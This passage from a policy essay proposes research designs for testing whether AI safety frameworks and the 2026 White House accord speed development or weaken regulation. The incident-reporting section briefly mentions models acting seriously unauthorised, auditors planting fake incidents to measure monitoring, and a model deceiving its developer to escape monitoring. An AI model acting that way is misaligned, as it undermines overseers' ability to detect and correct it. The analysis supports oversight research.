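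An ordinary regression would often give a much smaller p-value, but that p-value would be unreliable. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated a policy with no effect and 100 units that had not adopted it. A standard test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 84% of the time when one unit had adopted the policy, 35% with two and 15% with five. Adding dozens of small AI companies to the comparison group wouldn't help, because the problem is the small number of adopters.

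The permutation test also has a weakness, because it treats every arrangement of adopters as equally likely. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), such tests are exact only if chance decided who adopted the policy. AI companies choose whether to adopt, and the first to sign the 2023 commitments probably already differed from the rest, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* suggests. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes that permutation tests also do badly when adopters are systematically larger or smaller than the rest.

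Companies also tend to adopt standards together. Sixteen of them promised frameworks at the same summit in Seoul, which left hardly any companies to compare them with. The frameworks they wrote differ a good deal, and the four without a condition for halting development are arguably a different kind of standard from the other eight. In *Autoregressive models for panel data causal inference*, Antonelli, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) estimate the effects of state opioid laws using an assumption that fails if a policy comes in several versions, or if one state's policy affects another state's results. Both problems are worse for AI companies, which watch their rivals closely and compete for the same engineers.

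The next table shows how such spillovers affect a comparison between an adopter and a rival. It gives the number of extra models each releases in a year because of the adopter's framework.

| What the framework does | Adopter | Rival | Difference between them | Change for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures people who invest in any AI company | +2 | +2 | 0 | +4 |
| Draws engineers away from the rival | +2 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
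| Slows the adopter, whose customers go to the rival | −2 | +2 | −4 | 0 |

The critics are mostly worried about the first row, in which a comparison between companies wrongly shows no acceleration. In the second row, the comparison shows a large acceleration that hasn't happened. More data of the same kind would make both estimates more precise without correcting them.

### When more incidents mean more reporting

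A researcher might instead count accidents, on the theory that a company that feels safer will have more of them. But the number a company reports depends on how many it notices. Naloxone raised a similar difficulty, since people it saved could overdose again and add to the overdose count.

Suppose an AI company has 50 incidents a year in which a model does something seriously unauthorised. It notices a fifth of them and reports those 10. The company then adopts a standard that requires better monitoring. Incidents fall to 40, but it now notices 60% of them and reports 24. Reports have more than doubled, even though incidents have fallen by a fifth.

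An auditor could correct for this by planting harmless fake incidents and counting how many the company catches. If it catches 12 out of 20, it probably notices about 60% of real ones too, and dividing 24 by 0.6 gives the true figure of 40. The method works only if the planted incidents are about as hard to notice as real ones. The auditor would also have to run the same test before the standard took effect.

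Official statistics will be of limited help. California's Senate Bill 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state to publish an annual report on critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027. But the report will be anonymous and aggregated, so nobody outside government will be able to use it to compare companies that signed a code with those that didn't. The bill also defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt. Most break-ins like those of summer 2026 would apparently not qualify.

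### Survey experiments

There are few companies to compare, but a researcher can randomly assign large numbers of voters, officials, investors and engineers to read about a safety standard or not. Random assignment avoids the problem that companies choose whether to adopt a standard. The experiment also measures belief directly, whereas a blinded drug trial is designed to keep belief out of the comparison.

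The environmental survey by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz is a good model for surveying voters and officials about AI. Malhotra and colleagues decided what counted as a demanding promise by checking what the law required and what companies already did. For AI, a modest promise might be to hire an outside auditor, and a demanding one might be to stop training above a certain level of capability until the auditor approves. An AI survey should ask about at least two laws, one that copies the promise and one that goes further, because earlier research suggests a promise can help the first and hurt the second.

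An AI survey should show each person only one version of a code, because someone who reads about a code in the news has not just read about a better one. Showing several versions may understate the effect of a code that only part of an industry has signed. In the researchers' main results, a promise by half of the companies hardly affected Audubon supporters' views, but many of them had already considered a promise by every company, which makes a promise by half look weak. When the researchers counted only the first promise each person considered, in their appendix, a demanding promise by half of the industry cut support for a law by 8 points and a modest one by 6. Among people who had signed the climate petition, both cut support by 3 points.

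If about half of people support a law, such a survey would need roughly 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. It is easy to recruit that many voters, but at the response rates Malhotra and colleagues got from officials, it would take about 35,000 to 55,000 invitations. Their two lists held 62,158 and 55,854 names. Asking each person's opinion before and after would reduce the number needed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports on surveys from 2022 and 2023, so local officials will answer questions about AI, but they don't write the laws that bind frontier developers. Interviews with a few dozen congressional staff might be more informative.

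Researchers could also adapt the survey experiment in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, with randomly varied features. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies by only about 3 points, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. Adding an existing industry code as another feature would show whether such a code weakens the preference for government authority.

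They found that people who trusted technology companies were about as likely to support AI regulation as people who didn't. If safety standards reduced demand for law by making companies seem trustworthy, as the critics argue, we would expect people who trust companies to support regulation less. But the finding is only correlational, and it concerns regulation in general, whereas the critics worry most about strict limits.

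A company could test whether safety commitments attract engineers by running an experiment on real job adverts. Half of the people who see a vacancy would read that the company has promised to stop development under stated conditions, and the other half would read the same advert without that sentence. The company would then count applications from each group and ask the people it hired what they would otherwise have done. Drake Thomas said that Anthropic's policy had played some role in recruitment, and this experiment would measure the size of such an effect. To test the effect on investors, a study could have them read two versions of a prospectus and divide an imaginary sum between companies, though people spend imaginary money more freely than their own.

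All these experiments measure the effect of reading one more text. By the end of 2026, many participants, including those in the comparison group, will have been hearing AI companies' promises for three years, so the experiments will not detect any effect those promises have already had. A researcher could partly avoid this problem by testing a new promise that nobody has heard of, or by surveying people in countries where the codes got little coverage.

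### Legal thresholds

Because companies choose whether to adopt safety frameworks voluntarily, laws may offer a better test of the frameworks' effects. Senate Bill 53 requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also write and follow a safety framework. Two developers with revenue of $480 million and $520 million are probably much alike, so if the larger one attracts more money or moves faster afterwards, the framework is a plausible reason.

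Unfortunately, there may be no developers near the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that only two public models had exceeded 10²⁶ operations by April 2025, compared with about thirty above 10²⁵. It forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. But the largest developers' revenue is far above $500 million, so the design might eventually show only how a framework affects medium-sized developers, who are not the ones critics fear most.

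Developers can also avoid the computing threshold by stopping just short of it. A cluster of models slightly below 10²⁶ would suggest that developers see the rules as a burden, since developers who valued the legitimacy would have no reason to avoid them. Under California's law, officials reviewing its definitions each year are to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them. Clear thresholds are fairer but also easier to stay under. If the legislature later moves a threshold, researchers could make another comparison using the newly covered developers, who will not have chosen to be covered.

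Comparing states, as the naloxone researchers did, would not work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York as states with frontier AI laws, but companies don't train one model for Illinois and another for Ohio. People may also be less impressed by a framework that the law requires than by one that a company adopts voluntarily.

### What the company had planned

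The best evidence about a single decision is a document written before it. Suppose a company's December plan sets a release for 1 May after six weeks of testing. In March an auditor reports that the company's safeguards work well, and managers move the release to 10 April and cut testing to four weeks. If the meeting minutes record the audit as the reason, the change is risk compensation. If they mention only a rival's launch, competition is the more likely explanation.

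A single document like this can change a reasonable researcher's mind even when a statistical comparison of four labs, with a p-value of 1/6, can't. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the audit brought the release forward. Suppose also that minutes crediting the audit would exist in half of the cases where it did and in 5% of the cases where it didn't. After finding such minutes, the researcher should put the chance at about 71%.

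Companies' internal records would be hard to obtain. Companies would choose what to show, and managers who expect outsiders to read the minutes may write them with those readers in mind. California's law forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks and requires them to keep, for five years, anything they redact from the documents they publish, but neither rule covers ordinary release plans. To get the records, a researcher would need a company's consent, a court case or an auditor with broad access.

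### Things that should not change

Doleac and Mukherjee checked that naloxone laws had no apparent effect on deaths from heart disease. AI researchers could similarly check outcomes that a safety standard shouldn't affect. A safety framework for frontier models, for example, shouldn't increase investment in warehouse software or reduce support for food labelling laws. If investment in both frontier AI and warehouse software jumps after a new framework, cheaper credit is a better explanation than the framework. These outcomes must be unrelated enough to AI that the framework wouldn't affect them indirectly. If a framework makes AI in general look respectable, even a company that makes AI for accountants may benefit, and a researcher who used that company as a check would wrongly dismiss a real effect.

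Researchers can also use forecasts to estimate what would have happened. Before a code takes effect, critics and defenders could each state the chance of particular events, such as a strict federal law within a year. One common scoring method counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If a critic gives the law a 20% chance, a defender gives it 50%, and it doesn't pass, the critic scores 0.04 and the defender 0.25. A single event is weak evidence, since something with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. Over thirty or forty events, one side would probably start to look better informed.

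Forecasters could also estimate how likely a law is if a given company signs a code and how likely it is if the company doesn't. The difference between the two estimates wouldn't measure the effect of signing, since it would also reflect the possibility that the company signed because it expected a strict law.

### A study of the Accord's deadlines

Researchers could use several of these methods together to study the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text set no dates. The six signatories have since agreed to some, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The obvious comparison group is very small. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed (Stan, *‘This is a start’: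 Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026).

| Date | What the signatories have promised | What the researchers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Before 31 December 2026 | Nothing yet due | Publish their predictions, run the first survey, collect forecasts and ask all eight companies for sealed copies of their release plans |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls | Record which companies have done so, and what the auditors may see |
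| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Record compliance again and run the second survey in February |
| July 2027 | Nothing further due | Run the last survey, open the plans and score the forecasts |

Each survey would split 6,000 American voters at random into three groups of 2,000. The first group would read a neutral article about data centres, and the second a short, accurate account of the deadlines. The third would read the same account with three further facts: the promises are voluntary, the accord has no penalties, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish. Everyone would then say whether they support each of three laws: one giving the government access to new models before release, one that would only make the accord binding, and an unrelated one on food labels.

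If the accord displaces strict law, the second group should support early government access less than the first does. Its support for making the accord binding might stay the same or rise, and its views on food labels shouldn't change. If the third group's answers resemble the first group's, people were reassured by strengths that the accord doesn't have. With groups of this size, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.4 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 10,000 people in each group. Critics and defenders should agree beforehand on how small an effect they would consider unimportant.

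The researchers would use the release plans to test for risk compensation. In July they would compare each company's plans with what it did and ask for the records behind every large change. The critics' view would gain support if a company brought a release forward after a favourable audit, or dropped its own tests because an auditor was now running some. It would lose support if plans stayed the same or slipped because an auditor found a problem. A company's refusal to hand over its plans would be weak evidence, since it might only be protecting trade secrets.

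With eight companies, there are 28 ways to choose which two did not sign, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/28, or 3.6%, and 7.1% for a two-sided test. The result would be that low only if Microsoft and Amazon both sped up less than every signatory. Excluding Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, raises the figures to 4.8% and 9.5%. The non-signers are also not independent of the signatories, because Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Adoption was also far from random, because Meta, one of the companies in the study, largely wrote the promise. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

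The researchers would also record what members of Congress say about AI bills and the reasons they give. The strongest evidence would be a member who backed a strict law before the accord and later stopped supporting it because companies had hired auditors. Only members who keep their seats would be useful, because a new Congress takes office between the two deadlines and its average view could change even if no individual member changed their mind.

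Other events in the same weeks could produce changes that look like effects of the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the meeting that set the deadlines also discussed new discoveries about weaknesses in cryptography, which could alarm voters while the auditors reassure them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an executive order under which state agencies were to recommend, by mid-November, whether to require independent checks and emergency shutdown controls. Support for overriding state laws also predates the accord, since Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) appeared in June. Random assignment protects the survey because such events affect its three groups equally, but it doesn't protect the records from companies and Congress.

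Even a well-run study would leave the largest question open, because it could not show what Congress would have done without the companies' safety promises. The companies announced the accord in September, so some of its effect on opinion came before the first survey. The study would therefore measure how much dates and auditors add to a promise people had already heard, after three years of similar ones. An audit that ends in 2028 would also come too late to affect any of the results. Finally, the study would not show whether AI had become more dangerous, since a small acceleration could still be worth accepting if the auditors found serious faults and the companies fixed them.

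### Who should have to prove what?

Governments and companies have to make decisions before such studies are finished, and the results may be unclear. The burden of proof therefore matters, because the side that bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

One answer is that the burden of proof falls on developers, and on anyone who offers a safety standard as a reason to let them continue. A company that delays training a model can still train it later, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that kills everyone or ends human control. Miotti made this point with the comparison to nuclear plants. On this view, the lack of evidence that standards speed up AI shouldn't reassure anyone, since the relevant studies either don't exist or would be too weak to detect the effect. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents might well agree, given how clearly they put safety before innovation, although nobody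 asked them how much proof they would require.

Under a strict reading of this rule, a developer who must prove safety may never be able to build anything, because no test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Some critics would welcome that. Others want a standard that a careful company could meet, which requires somebody to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable.

The opposite answer places the burden of proof on people who say that a safety measure backfires, because abandoning a good measure can also do irreversible harm. If a company relaxes its security and someone steals a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies. American needle exchanges are a precedent. The federal government demanded proof that they were safe but would not pay for the research, and people who caught HIV in the meantime could not be cured.

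How much evidence it is reasonable to require depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that dropping a standard that works would do 1 unit of harm, and keeping one that backfires would do 9. It is then better to drop the standard if the chance that it backfires is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, that chance has to be above 50%. The usual 5% threshold for statistical significance has no special role in this calculation, and data from four labs would never meet it.

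The calculation also covers only two options, keeping a standard or dropping it. Legislators who worry that a voluntary code will displace a law can keep the code and pass the law. So a politician who says the code makes a law unnecessary should have to show that the code achieves what the law would. A critic who wants companies to give up their safety frameworks has a different and harder claim to prove, because giving up the frameworks would also remove their safeguards.

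AI companies hold most of the evidence, whichever side has to persuade. Legal systems often separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, and AI companies could reasonably be required to produce evidence even where their critics have to make the case. California already requires some disclosure. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, by default every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the researchers who could test the critics' claims will not be able to read them.
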